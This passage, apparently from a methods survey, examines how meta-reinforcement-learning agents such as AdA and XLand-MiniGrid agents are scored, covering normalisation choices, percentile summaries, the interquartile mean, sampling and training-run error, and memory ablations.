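$$s_m(k)=\frac{R_m(k)}{N_m}$$

Here $R_m(k)$ is the reward in the last trial of a *k*-trial episode on task $m$, and $N_m$ is the normaliser. The same $N_m$ has to apply at every trial budget. If each budget had its own normaliser, a perfect player of 3 Spheres Jumbled would score 1 with either one trial or three, and the scores would not show its adaptation gain.

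### Dividing by a fine-tuned copy

The best achievable reward is unknown for most of AdA's test tasks, so Bauer and colleagues estimated it by training a copy of AdA further on the test tasks. They measured the copy's last-trial reward at budgets of up to 13 trials and normalised scores by the highest value. For the hand-written tasks, they fine-tuned AdA on those instead. The agent being tested does not learn from this extra training, so the tasks are still held out for it.

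A score of 1 therefore means that the agent did as well as a copy of AdA that had practised the task, which may be less than the true maximum. The copy has the same network and background as AdA and may share its weaknesses. In Spacer Tool and Transform to Transport, the player must bring two objects together without lifting or touching them. The fine-tuned agent that gave AdA its demonstrations failed at both, although human players could solve Spacer Tool. If that agent also supplied the normalisers, a successful person's score would be very large, because a good reward would be divided by a number close to zero. One such score could dominate an average but would have little effect on a median.

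Taking the highest of several measurements creates an error in the other direction. Suppose the copy is equally good at six budgets and each measurement has a standard error of 0.06, the worst case for AdA's 50-run averages. The highest of the six will exceed the true value by about 0.08 on average, so a perfect agent would score about 0.93. A tester can avoid this by choosing the best budget with one set of runs and measuring the reward at that budget with another.

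### Dividing by the Nash value of a population

The first version of XLand had games for two or three players, so an agent's reward also depended on its co-players. Stooke and colleagues based their normaliser on a population $\Pi_t$ of trained agents. They measured how well an agent $\pi$ with goal $g$ does with the least favourable co-players from that population, and then compared this with the best that the population could achieve:

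$$\operatorname{perf}(\pi\mid g,\Pi_t)=\min_{(\pi_j,\,g_j)}\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[R_\pi\big(w,(g,g_2,\dots,g_n),(\pi_2,\dots,\pi_n)\big)\right]$$

$$\operatorname{norm}(g\mid\Pi_t)=\max_{\pi}\,\operatorname{perf}(\pi\mid g,\Pi_t)$$

$$\widehat{\operatorname{perf}}(\pi\mid g,\Pi_t)=\frac{\operatorname{perf}(\pi\mid g,\Pi_t)}{\operatorname{norm}(g\mid\Pi_t)}$$

Here $w$ is the world, and $g_j$ and $\pi_j$ are the goals and policies of the co-players. The minimum and maximum are taken over mixtures as well as single policies, where a mixture picks one of the population's policies at random with fixed probabilities. The normaliser is the game's Nash value, the reward that the best mixture can guarantee whatever the co-players do.

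For example, suppose that agents A and B can each play with co-player X or Y, and earn these rewards:

| | With X | With Y | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A a quarter of the time, otherwise B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No other mixture guarantees more than 5, so the normaliser is 5, and the scores are 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. A new agent, C, earns 7 with either co-player and so scores 1.4. Adding C to the population raises the normaliser to 7, which reduces C's score to 1, A's to 0.29 and B's to 0.57, although A and B play as before.

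During training, Stooke and colleagues added each generation of agents to the population and updated the normalisers on the validation tasks, so the target rose as the agents improved. Validation scores from different generations are therefore not comparable. For the test results, they kept the co-players and normalisers fixed, and the final agent's median score was 1.12. It could exceed 1 because the formula limits scores to 1 only for members of the population, and on many tasks this agent did better than the older agents used to set the test normalisers.

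The formula averages over worlds before dividing, so each goal has a single normaliser. AdA uses a separate normaliser for each combination of goal and world, which makes it easier to tell whether a low score reflects a hard layout or poor performance.

### Known maxima and success rates

In simple environments, researchers can calculate the maximum reward. A successful trial in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), and a failed one earns 0. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides this reward by the reward for the shortest solution, whose length the researchers estimated for each environment. If the limit is 100 steps and the shortest solution takes 10, the maximum is 0.91. An agent that takes 40 steps earns 0.64, so its score is 0.64 / 0.91, or about 0.70.

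Even a crude upper limit on reward can be useful. A trial in the first XLand lasted 900 steps, so no agent could earn more than 900. On a selection of hand-written tasks, the final agent of Stooke and colleagues earned 39% of this limit zero-shot and 77% after fine-tuning. They call the limit very loose, because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects, so dividing by it can only make a score too low. Dividing by the fine-tuned agent's reward instead gives 0.39 / 0.77, or about 51%, which can only be too high, apart from noise. The agent's zero-shot reward was therefore between 39% and 51% of the best possible total. Reporting this range is more informative than choosing one of the two figures.

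Success rates need no normaliser because they already lie between 0 and 1, and *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) leaves them as they are for this reason. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports them for RL² and other agents on simulated robot tasks under two versions of the reward function, whose raw rewards would be hard to compare. However, success rates ignore how well the agent solves the task. In Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA's rewards of 13 and 16 would both count as a success, and its refinement between the second and third trials would not show.

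### Where zero is, and what one means

Dividing by a maximum does not make zero mean "no skill". Many researchers therefore subtract a minimum first, as in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026):

$$\tilde J=\frac{J-J^{\min}}{J^{\max}-J^{\min}}$$

The minimum is often the reward of an agent that acts at random. For a task in which a simulated humanoid crawls, *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* lists a random score of about 273 and an "optimal" score of 700. A reward of 486 would score 0.69 if divided by the optimal score, but 0.50 if the random score were first subtracted from both. AdA's scores are calculated without subtracting a minimum, so an agent that stands still can get full marks in the Don't Act task.

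The upper reference is often another agent. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) divides scores by the mean score of one learning method, so a score of 1 matches that method, and the other methods get high scores on any task where it does badly. *Vintix II* (2026) scores an in-context learner on a scale from a random agent (0) to the demonstrator that produced its training data (1). Its demonstrators for the Meta-World robot tasks are at least as good as those in some earlier papers, so the same score can require a higher reward than in those papers. For example, if a random agent gets a reward of 0, a reward of 60 scores 0.75 against a demonstrator that gets 80, but 0.60 against one that gets 100.

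Some researchers also clip their scores. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets scores below the random agent's to 0 and scores above the expert's to the maximum. Clipping keeps scores within a fixed range but hides evidence that the normaliser is too low. The median of 1.12 in the first XLand, for example, would have appeared as 1.

### What a wrong normaliser does to the results

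Suppose the true maximum on a task is 10, but the fine-tuned copy reaches only 4. If we divide scores by 4 instead of 10, an agent that improves from 1 to 3 appears to go from 0.25 to 0.75 rather than from 0.1 to 0.3, and its adaptation gain looks like 0.5 instead of 0.2. A reader would conclude that the agent has nearly mastered the task, although it misses 70% of the reward. If the agent later earned 5, it would score 1.25, which is above the supposed maximum of 1.

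In general, the reported score is the true score multiplied by $M/N$, where $M$ is the true maximum and $N$ is the normaliser. The gain is multiplied by the same factor, which is 2.5 here. The ratio of the few-shot score to the zero-shot score stays correct, at 3 on either scale.

The error also changes the task's position among the others. In this example, the true maximum is 10 on all five tasks, and only the normaliser for task A is wrong:

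| Task | Reward | Normaliser | True score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The agent's worst task now appears to be its second best. The 20th percentile score, which the agent reaches or exceeds on four of the five tasks, rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the median rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If such errors moved 50 of the worst 200 tasks in a set of 1,000 into the upper half, the reported 20th percentile would actually be the 25th. Such errors are most likely on hard tasks, where the fine-tuned copy may also have failed, so they are especially likely to distort low percentiles.

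Using the same normaliser for all agents preserves their order on each task, but their overall order can still depend on the normaliser chosen. Suppose that scores on three tasks are each divided by the maximum of 10, and that one agent earns 2, 5 and 6 while another earns 4, 4 and 7. The first agent has the higher median, 0.5 against 0.4. If the normaliser for the first task is 4 instead of 10, the second agent has the higher median, 0.7 against 0.5.

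A score above 1 can come from a normaliser that is too low or from noise in the agent's own score. Repeating the agent's runs helps to distinguish the two, because an excess caused by noise in those runs should shrink. A normaliser can also be too low when no score exceeds 1. In the first example, the agent earned 3 against a normaliser of 4, so its score stayed below 1 despite the error.

### Comparing people with agents

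Bauer and colleagues plotted the median scores of AdA and of human players at each trial budget in two ways. The first plot uses the normaliser described above for both. Some people had reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so for the second plot they divided AdA's medians by its highest median and the human medians by the highest human median. For example, if AdA's median rose from 0.4 to 0.8 and the human median from 0.3 to 0.6, both curves would run from 0.5 to 1.

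This second normalisation shows how quickly each type of player approaches its own best result. It no longer shows which type is better or whether either is close to the maximum. A group that scored 0.1 at every budget would appear as a flat line at 1, as would a group that played perfectly from the start. The normalisation also hides differences in the size of the gain. In the example, AdA gains 0.4 and people gain 0.3, but both gains become 0.5.

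The method corrects for lag only if lag reduces every score by the same proportion. Suppose that without lag, people would satisfy the goal for 10 seconds with one trial and for 20 seconds with five. If lag halves both times, the curve still runs from 0.5 to 1. If lag instead shortens both times by 5 seconds, they become 5 and 15 seconds, and the curve starts at 0.33. People would then seem to improve more than they do. Adding a similar delay to the agent's controls would make the comparison fair more directly.

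The highest scores should also come from the same range of trial budgets. If an agent's best score came from 13 trials and the human best from eight, the agent's curve would look lower at eight trials only because the agent had more trials in which to improve.

### What to disclose about a normaliser

XLand is not publicly available, as Nikulin and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot check AdA's normalisers by fine-tuning an agent on the same tasks and must rely on published figures. For the 30 single-player hand-written tasks, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* shows the raw rewards of AdA, people and the fine-tuned agent, so readers can judge each task without the normalised score.

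A report that uses normalised scores should include:

- **The source of the normaliser.** For a fine-tuned agent, this means its starting point, the length of the extra training, the trial budgets and the number of runs. For a population, it means the members and the date of the last update.
- **The raw reward and the normaliser for every task**, so that readers can recalculate the scores if someone finds a better solution.
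- **The formula**, including any minimum that the researchers subtract and any clipping.
- **The number of tasks with scores above 1**, and how far above 1 they are.
- **The treatment of tasks on which the normaliser is zero or close to it.** Dropping them removes tasks that the reference agent could not solve, which may be the hardest in the set.
- **A second set of results with a different normaliser**, such as the longest time for which the goal could hold. If the ranking of the agents changes, it depends on the choice of normaliser.

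## How percentiles summarise performance across tasks

A test on 1,000 held-out tasks produces 1,000 normalised scores for each trial budget. Averaging these scores hides how they vary across tasks. An agent that scores 0.5 on every task has the same average as one that scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest. A percentile curve distinguishes these two agents. To draw it, the tester sorts an agent's task scores from lowest to highest and plots the score at each percentile.

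### How to read a percentile curve

The score at the *p*th percentile is the highest score that the agent reaches or exceeds on at least (100 − *p*)% of the tasks:

$$Q(p)=\max\left\{x:\ \frac{\#\{m:\ s_m\ge x\}}{n}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{p}{100}\right\}$$

Here $s_m$ is the score on task $m$ and $n$ is the number of tasks. If an agent scores 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on five tasks, its 20th percentile score is 0.2, because it scores at least 0.2 on four of the five. Some software interpolates between neighbouring scores and would give 0.16. With 1,000 tasks, the two methods usually give similar results.

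The curve runs from the agent's worst task (the 0th percentile) through the median (the 50th) to its best task (the 100th). The average height of the curve is the mean score. If the curve stays at zero up to the 12th percentile and then rises, the agent earns some reward on about 88% of the tasks.

The curve does not show which task produced each score. Testers sort the scores separately for each agent and each number of trials, so the task at the 20th percentile with one trial may be at the 70th with five.

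### Comparing whole curves

Stooke and colleagues used percentile curves to compare agents in the first XLand. They wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible and are competent on as many as possible, and they preferred broad ability to narrow ability. An average can hide failures on a small part of the task space because they hardly change it. The worst score depends on a single task, so if one task is impossible, every agent's worst score is 0 and the measure cannot show progress.

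Their solution was to describe each agent by 51 numbers, its scores at every whole percentile from the 0th to the 50th. Agent A is better than agent B only if none of A's 51 values is lower and at least one is higher:

$$A\succ B\iff Q_A(p)\ge Q_B(p)\ \text{for all } p\in\{0,\dots,50\}\ \text{and}\ Q_A(p)>Q_B(p)\ \text{for some } p$$

This is a Pareto comparison, in which a gain at one percentile cannot make up for a loss at another.

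Stopping at the median prevents an agent from getting credit for excelling at a minority of tasks. If a specialist scores 0.9 on nine of 20 tasks and 0 on the other eleven, all 51 of its percentile values are 0, so an agent that scores 0.5 on every task is better. If the specialist scores 0.9 on eleven tasks instead of nine, its values from the 45th percentile upwards are 0.9, and neither agent is better.

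The rule therefore leaves many pairs of agents unranked, and noise makes this worse. An agent that improves at 50 of the 51 percentiles but drops by 0.001 at the 0th does not count as better, even though the 0th percentile depends on a single task.

### Why AdA's developers chose the 20th percentile

Comparing agents by a single percentile always ranks them, apart from exact ties. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* usually summarises AdA's scores by the 20th percentile, mainly because it gives a lower bound for most tasks. If the 20th percentile score is 0.5, the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks. Bauer and colleagues also wanted to reward progress on many tasks rather than further gains on a few outliers, and they report that their results hold across a range of percentiles.

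Nikulin and colleagues follow this practice in XLand-MiniGrid and recommend it to others for comparing algorithms. They argue that easy tasks dominate the average, whereas the purpose of meta-reinforcement learning is to produce agents that can adapt to most new tasks.

A low percentile reveals failure on a large group of hard tasks, which the average hides. This is a stronger reason to report percentiles than their resistance to outliers. Outliers can badly distort an average when scores have no upper limit, but AdA's scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so a single task out of 1,000 can change the average by only about 0.001.

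The 20th percentile score is a lower bound for only the 80% of tasks above it. An agent with a 20th percentile score of 0.5 may still score 0 on almost a fifth of the tasks, and those tasks could be the ones that matter most in a particular use.

A percentile also depends on the mix of tasks. If an agent scores 0 on 30% of a test set, its 20th percentile score is 0. If the tester then doubles the set by adding easy tasks, the agent scores 0 on only 15% of the tasks, and its 20th percentile score becomes positive. Percentile scores from different test sets are therefore not comparable.

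### Ranking agents over several trial budgets

For the hand-written tasks, Bauer and colleagues used the median instead of the 20th percentile. They applied the Pareto rule to the medians at each trial budget, then used Nash averaging to reduce the medians to a single rating for each agent. Nash averaging treats the evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks a trial budget. The payoff is the agent's median score at that budget, and the second player tries to keep it low. At equilibrium, the second player picks each budget with a fixed probability, and an agent's rating is its expected payoff against that mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread probabilities (the maximum-entropy equilibrium).

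An agent that is at least as good at every budget can never get a lower rating. Bauer and colleagues also state, without a proof, that two agents get the same rating whenever neither is better under the Pareto rule. This does not hold if the payoffs are the medians themselves. Take the two agents from the earlier example, which tie under the Pareto rule:

| Agent | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
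| Generaliser | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Adapter | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The second player always picks *k* = 1, where both agents do worst, so the ratings are 0.5 and 0.4. Medians usually rise with the budget, so the rating tends to equal the zero-shot median, which is odd for a measure of adaptation.

Subtracting the average of all agents at each budget would make these two agents tie, but it does not solve the problem in general. Suppose three agents have medians of (0.5, 0.6), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.4, 0.9) at the two budgets. The second player would then pick each budget half the time, and the agents' ratings would be −0.03, −0.03 and 0.07, although none is better than another under the Pareto rule.

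Bauer and colleagues used this rating to choose training settings, so the problem does not affect the scores they report for the finished agent. Anyone applying the Pareto rule can compare the medians directly and leave some agents unranked.

### A curve can rise while most tasks get worse

Percentile curves are often used as evidence of adaptation, with one curve for each trial budget. If the curve for five trials lies above the curve for one trial, it is tempting to conclude that the agent improved on most tasks. The following example shows why this is a mistake:

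| Task | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The sorted scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with one trial, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 with five. Every sorted value rose, and so did the 20th percentile (from 0.2 to 0.3), the median (from 0.4 to 0.5) and the mean (from 0.4 to 0.52), but the agent got worse on four of the five tasks. Task A moved from the bottom of the order to the top, and each of the other tasks moved down one place.

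The reverse can also happen. If the two columns of scores were swapped, the agent would improve on four out of five tasks while the whole curve fell.

The curves contain some information about individual gains. The average vertical distance between two curves equals the mean gain per task. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no task can gain more than 1, so an average distance of 0.2 means that at least 20% of the tasks improved. We can sometimes infer more from the shape of the curves. For example, if an agent scores 0 on every task with one trial, any task with a positive score after more trials must have improved.

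#### The evidence that AdA improved on over 80% of tasks

Bauer and colleagues report adaptation on over 80% of single-player tasks and almost 90% of two-player test tasks, the latter for a version of AdA trained on both kinds. In both cases their evidence is a set of percentile curves, and they do not publish the gains on individual test tasks. The curves show that scores rose over most of the percentile range, which is not quite the same as showing that the agent improved on that share of tasks.

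The claim is still plausible. More experience of a task should seldom make a competent agent worse at it, and a reshuffle as extreme as the one in the example would be strange. Bauer and colleagues also plot the rewards on each of the 30 single-player hand-written tasks, and most of these show improvement. But the 80% figure is unconfirmed, and the researchers could check it from scores they must already have.

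Percentile curves can overlap even when scores on individual tasks differ, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. AdA's first-trial scores produce almost identical curves in one-trial and eight-trial episodes, and Bauer and colleagues conclude that AdA does not use the trial counter in any way that affects its first-trial score. Gains and losses would have to cancel at every percentile to hide such an effect, so the conclusion is probably right.

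#### Measuring gains task by task

The remedy is to compute each task's gain before sorting. In the example, the sorted gains are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +1.0, so the median gain is −0.1 and the problem is obvious. A scatter plot of few-shot against zero-shot scores also shows this, along with which tasks had room to improve.

A good report would give the shares of tasks where performance clearly improved, clearly worsened or showed no clear change. Counting the tasks with a positive gain is not enough, because noise alone would make about half of them positive. AdA's average over 50 runs has a standard deviation of up to 0.06 per task, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of up to 0.085. On the noisiest tasks, only a gain above about 0.17 is clearly distinguishable from zero.

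### Sampling error in a percentile

A test set is usually a sample from a much larger number of possible tasks, and another sample would give a somewhat different 20th percentile score. The size of this error is easy to calculate. Each sampled task has a 20% chance of falling below the true 20th percentile. Among *n* tasks, the number that do has a mean of 0.2*n* and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{n\times 0.2\times 0.8}.$$

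For 1,000 tasks, this gives 200 ± 12.6. The 95% interval therefore runs from about the 175th lowest score to the 225th, or from the 17.5th to the 22.5th percentile of the sample. The same calculation for other test sets gives:

| Number of tasks | Where this number occurs | Interval in ranks | Interval in percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AdA's single-player hand-written tasks | 2 to 10 | 7th to 33rd |
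| 216 | A subset of AdA's two-player test tasks | 32 to 55 | 15th to 25th |
| 1,000 | AdA's main test set | 175 to 225 | 17.5th to 22.5th |
| 4,096 | XLand-MiniGrid's test set | 769 to 869 | 18.8th to 21.2th |

(The approximation is rough for 30 tasks. The exact probability that ranks 2 to 10 enclose the true value is 93%.)

The tester converts the percentile interval into scores by reading the curve at each end of the interval. If the curve rises from 0.30 at the 17.5th percentile to 0.40 at the 22.5th, the 95% interval for the 20th percentile score is 0.30 to 0.40. Where the curve is flat, the same number of tasks gives a much narrower interval.

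With 30 tasks, the 20th percentile is too uncertain for most purposes. The median is not much better, since its 95% interval runs from about the 10th lowest score to the 21st. Strictly, these intervals apply only to random samples, and designers chose AdA's hand-written tasks deliberately. The intervals still roughly show how much the result depends on a handful of tasks.

When two agents are tested on the same tasks, their sampling errors partly cancel, because a sample with many hard tasks lowers both scores. Comparing their separate intervals is therefore too cautious. A better method is to resample the tasks with replacement thousands of times, compute the difference between the agents' percentile scores on each new set, and use the spread of those differences to form an interval.

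Noise in the individual scores causes another error, which does not shrink as the number of tasks grows. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.5 on every task and each measurement has a standard error of 0.06. Sorting puts the unlucky measurements at the bottom, so the measured 20th percentile score is about 0.45. Fewer repetitions per task would lower it further, so a fair comparison of two agents at a low percentile requires the same number of repetitions per task for both.

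### The case for the interquartile mean

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how researchers summarise results over many tasks. They trained five algorithms on 26 Atari games, 100 times each. They then repeatedly sampled a few of these runs to see what a typical paper, with only three or five runs, might have reported.

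The median score varied so much between these sets that two algorithms could swap rank. Reliable medians would have needed about 50 to 100 runs. The median was also biased with few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a competitor.

Their other criticism, which applies however many runs there are, is that an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without affecting its median. The problem with the mean is that a few games with enormous scores can dominate it. In another set of Atari results, for example, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game.

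Agarwal and colleagues recommend three tools:

- **The interquartile mean**, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the median from one set of runs to another, and outliers affect it less than the mean.
- **Performance profiles**, which show the share of runs that score above each possible value. This is essentially a percentile curve with its axes swapped: if the 20th percentile score is 0.5, about 80% of the scores are at or above 0.5.
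- **Bootstrap intervals**, which show how much a result might change with new training runs. For each task, a program draws runs at random from those available, with replacement, and recomputes the summary. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

They also suggest reporting the probability that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task, and the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as 1.

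Bauer and colleagues cite this work when they introduce the 20th percentile. The work notes that readers can find any percentile on a performance profile, but it favours the interquartile mean as a single figure, and that mean leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, where the 20th percentile lies.

#### What each summary leaves out

The differences are easiest to see with four imaginary agents on the same 20 tasks:

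| Scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on all 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 on 5, 1 on 15 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 on 9, 0.9 on 11 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0 on 3, 0.6 on 17 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The 20th percentile does not distinguish the top two agents, although one has perfect scores on 15 tasks. The agent with nine complete failures has an excellent median score but an interquartile mean of only 0.54. In the bottom row, only the mean reflects the three failures.

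If an agent fails on more than a fifth of the tasks, its 20th percentile score is 0 however well it does on the others. An agent that fails on 25% of the tasks therefore gets the same score as one that fails on 90%. Stooke and colleagues raised this objection to using the worst score. Nikulin and colleagues ran into the problem when they gave their agent images instead of symbolic descriptions of the grid, and its 20th percentile score was close to zero. A score that low cannot guide improvement, and the share of tasks on which the agent earns any reward is more informative.

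The interquartile mean suits comparisons of overall performance when there are only a few runs, but it is a poor test of whether an agent adapts to most tasks. An agent's scores on its worst quarter of tasks could fall from 0.5 to 0 without changing the interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues found that some rankings changed when they used the optimality gap, and that recent Atari algorithms seemed to do worse on games where they were below human level, despite higher typical scores. This supports looking at the lower end of the curve as well.

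For scores that never exceed 1, the optimality gap with a target of 1 is one minus the mean. The mean is therefore less misleading than in Atari when the normaliser keeps scores within bounds, and is worth reporting beside a low percentile.

Publishing the whole curve avoids having to choose a percentile, but it often doesn't show which method is better. Agarwal and colleagues note that on benchmarks with many tasks, one profile is rarely above another throughout, and profiles often cross several times. The Pareto rule of Stooke and colleagues has the same problem, even though it uses only the lower half of the curve. A researcher who needs a single number should choose the percentile before seeing the results. Bauer and colleagues show some comparisons at the median, some at the 20th percentile and many at both. Readers can check whether the choice of percentile matters only in the comparisons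 that show both.

#### Runs or tasks

A performance profile can treat every run as a separate score or average the runs on each task first. Agarwal and colleagues prefer separate runs because the resulting profile is unbiased and varies less. Bauer and colleagues average 50 repetitions of each task before sorting the scores, so their curve shows how average scores vary across tasks.

Averaging the attempts at each task before taking a percentile changes the result when success depends on luck. In 3 Spheres Jumbled, a perfect agent with one trial succeeds a third of the time. On a test set of only such tasks, it would average about 0.33 on each one, so its 20th percentile score would also be about 0.33. If the tester sorted single attempts instead, two thirds of them would be 0, and so would the 20th percentile. Averaging first is right for finding out how many tasks an agent can handle, while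 sorting single attempts shows how often a user would see it fail.

### Variation between training runs

A larger test set reduces the error from sampling tasks, but it cannot show how the results would change if the researchers trained the agent again. Training from different random starting weights produces different agents, and one of them may score well by chance.

To measure this variation, Bauer and colleagues trained a small version of AdA, with 76 million parameters, five times. The standard deviation across the five agents was at most 0.04 for the median and 0.02 for the 20th percentile. Because these values were low, they trained each variant only once when comparing AdA's components.

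The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times that of one run. With the largest standard deviations Bauer and colleagues observed, a gap between two equally good variants would have to exceed about 0.11 in the median or 0.055 in the 20th percentile to be surprising at the 95% level. They report that the differences in their comparisons are well above one standard deviation, which is reassuring for the large effects but not for the small ones. The five runs all used the same design, and a variant that is harder to train may vary more between runs.

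The bootstrap that Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeps the tasks fixed, so it measures only the variation between runs. This is reasonable for Atari, where the 26 games are the whole benchmark. For an agent tested on tasks sampled from a generator, its confidence interval would leave out the sampling error described above.

The resampling also needs a change for agents like AdA. In the Atari experiments, each game had its own training runs, so the program could draw runs independently for each game. AdA learns all its tasks in one training run, and a poor run may lower its scores on every task. Suppose that training luck shifts an agent's scores on all 1,000 tasks by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.04. With five separately trained agents, the standard error of the mean is 0.04/√5, or about 0.018. Drawing runs independently for each task would treat the 5,000 scores as unrelated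 and give an error of about 0.0006, which is about 30 times too small. The program should instead draw whole agents and then draw tasks, so that the interval includes variation between training runs and between tasks.

The percentile should be calculated for each trained agent before averaging across agents, because a user gets one agent, not an average of several. Suppose one agent scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 on five tasks and another scores 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Each has a 20th percentile score of 0. Averaging the agents' scores on each task first gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, and a 20th percentile score of 0.5, which is higher than either agent's.

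### How recent papers report their results

Recent work has adopted some of these tools, but low percentiles have not become standard, even on benchmarks designed for them. Tarasov and colleagues use performance profiles and interquartile means for their main experiments, but for XLand-MiniGrid they report means and standard deviations over four training runs. The average return in the last trial was 0.21 ± 0.02 with Algorithm Distillation and 0.45 ± 0.05 with their best method. They do not give the 20th percentile in that comparison, although three of them also worked on XLand-MiniGrid, which recommends it. A mean of 0.45 could reflect moderate success on every task or complete failure on half of them.

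*Vintix II* gives an interquartile mean for each task and marks which tasks were in the training set. On five held-out robot tasks from Meta-World, the agent scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The mean of 0.18 doesn't show that the agent achieves almost nothing on two of them. It also scores 0 on one of the training tasks, pushing a coffee cup. Readers can calculate any summary from such a table, so it is more useful than a single percentile when there are only a few tasks.

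*PACE* (2026), which introduces a method for choosing training levels automatically, reports the mean and standard deviation of success rates over ten training runs for each of 12 held-out MiniGrid levels. On a level with 16 rooms, PACE had a success rate of 0.819 ± 0.305, and an earlier method, ACCEL, had 0.934 ± 0.195. The difference of 0.115 is about as large as its standard error, so it is weak evidence that either method is better on this level.

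The standard deviations also show that the runs varied widely. A variant of prioritised level replay, the method behind AdA's curriculum, scored 0.520 ± 0.431 on the same level. When success rates average near one half, their standard deviation cannot be much above 0.5, so many of the ten agents probably solved the level almost every time or almost never. Few would have scored near the mean, and listing all ten results would have shown this directly.

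## What has been found to raise zero-shot and few-shot scores

AdA improves over successive trials without losing zero-shot performance. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA's zero-shot scores on the 1,000 test tasks matched those of the single-trial baseline. With more trials, its scores rose on over 80% of the tasks, as far as percentile curves can show this. The improvement was especially large on the second trial and continued with further trials. Raw rewards on the 30 single-player hand-written tasks also show no loss in one-trial play.

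The match with the baseline may depend on the kind of task. AdA earns about the same in its first trial whether it has one trial or eight, so it gives up no measurable reward to explore. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this may be the best policy in XLand, or that training may have discouraged giving up more reward to explore, because it counts the reward from every trial and discounts later rewards. In either case, the match is weak evidence about tasks where exploring means giving up reward, such as the lever and the two boxes.

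Bauer and colleagues trained a second version of AdA on an equal mixture of one-player and two-player tasks, in which both players share a goal. It improved on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. They also took 216 two-player tasks that one player can solve alone, and paired AdA either with a copy of itself or with a player that acts at random. The two copies did much better, with one trial and with several, and the researchers conclude that the copies divide the work. But a random partner is an imperfect control, because it can trigger a dead-end rule and spoil the task. A comparison with a partner that stands still would show more clearly how much a second competent player adds.

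To find out what produces these results, Bauer and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time:

| What changed | Values compared | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Recurrent network without and with attention, Transformer-XL | AdA adapts only with attention |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Few-shot scores rise most |
| Curriculum | Random tasks, simple filter, prioritised level replay | Zero-shot and few-shot scores both rise |
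| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Scores rise, especially at the 20th percentile |
| Network size | 6 million to 265 million Transformer parameters | Zero-shot and few-shot scores both rise |
| Teacher | None, or a smaller or equally large network | Few-shot scores rise, and the largest network depends on it |
| Longest training episode | 6 or 24 trials | Scores in late trials rise |

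### Memory

The comparison of memory types used a Transformer, a plain recurrent network, and a recurrent network with attention. Each had 76 million parameters and was trained for 50 billion steps. The plain recurrent network failed to adapt, but adding attention over 64 stored activations recovered most of the Transformer's performance. The network stored every eighth activation, so these 64 reached back 512 steps.

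Attention alone is not enough. Bauer and colleagues cite an earlier agent with a small Transformer that did only slightly better than a random heuristic in Alchemy, the benchmark that inspired XLand's production rules.

#### Longer memories

Lengthening the Transformer's memory raised AdA's scores, particularly with many trials and on the lower percentiles. Scores with five trials kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps. This is probably because a memory of 1,800 steps stores only the last 300 steps directly, while one of 4,200 steps stores 700. The agent can apparently use directly stored steps more easily than the traces of older events that pass from layer to layer.

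Longer memories need more computation per step, but they were still worthwhile when every agent had the same total compute. With that compute, the agent with the shortest memory trained for 31 billion steps and the one with the longest for 8 billion.

#### A memory that learns during the trial

A more recent design, *METTA*, divides the memory into two parts. Within a trial, the memory is a small neural network that keeps learning as the agent acts. The agent converts each new observation, along with its previous action and reward, into two vectors, a key $\mathbf{k}_t$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_t$. A gradient step then makes the memory network $f_{\mathcal{M}}$ better at predicting the value from the key:

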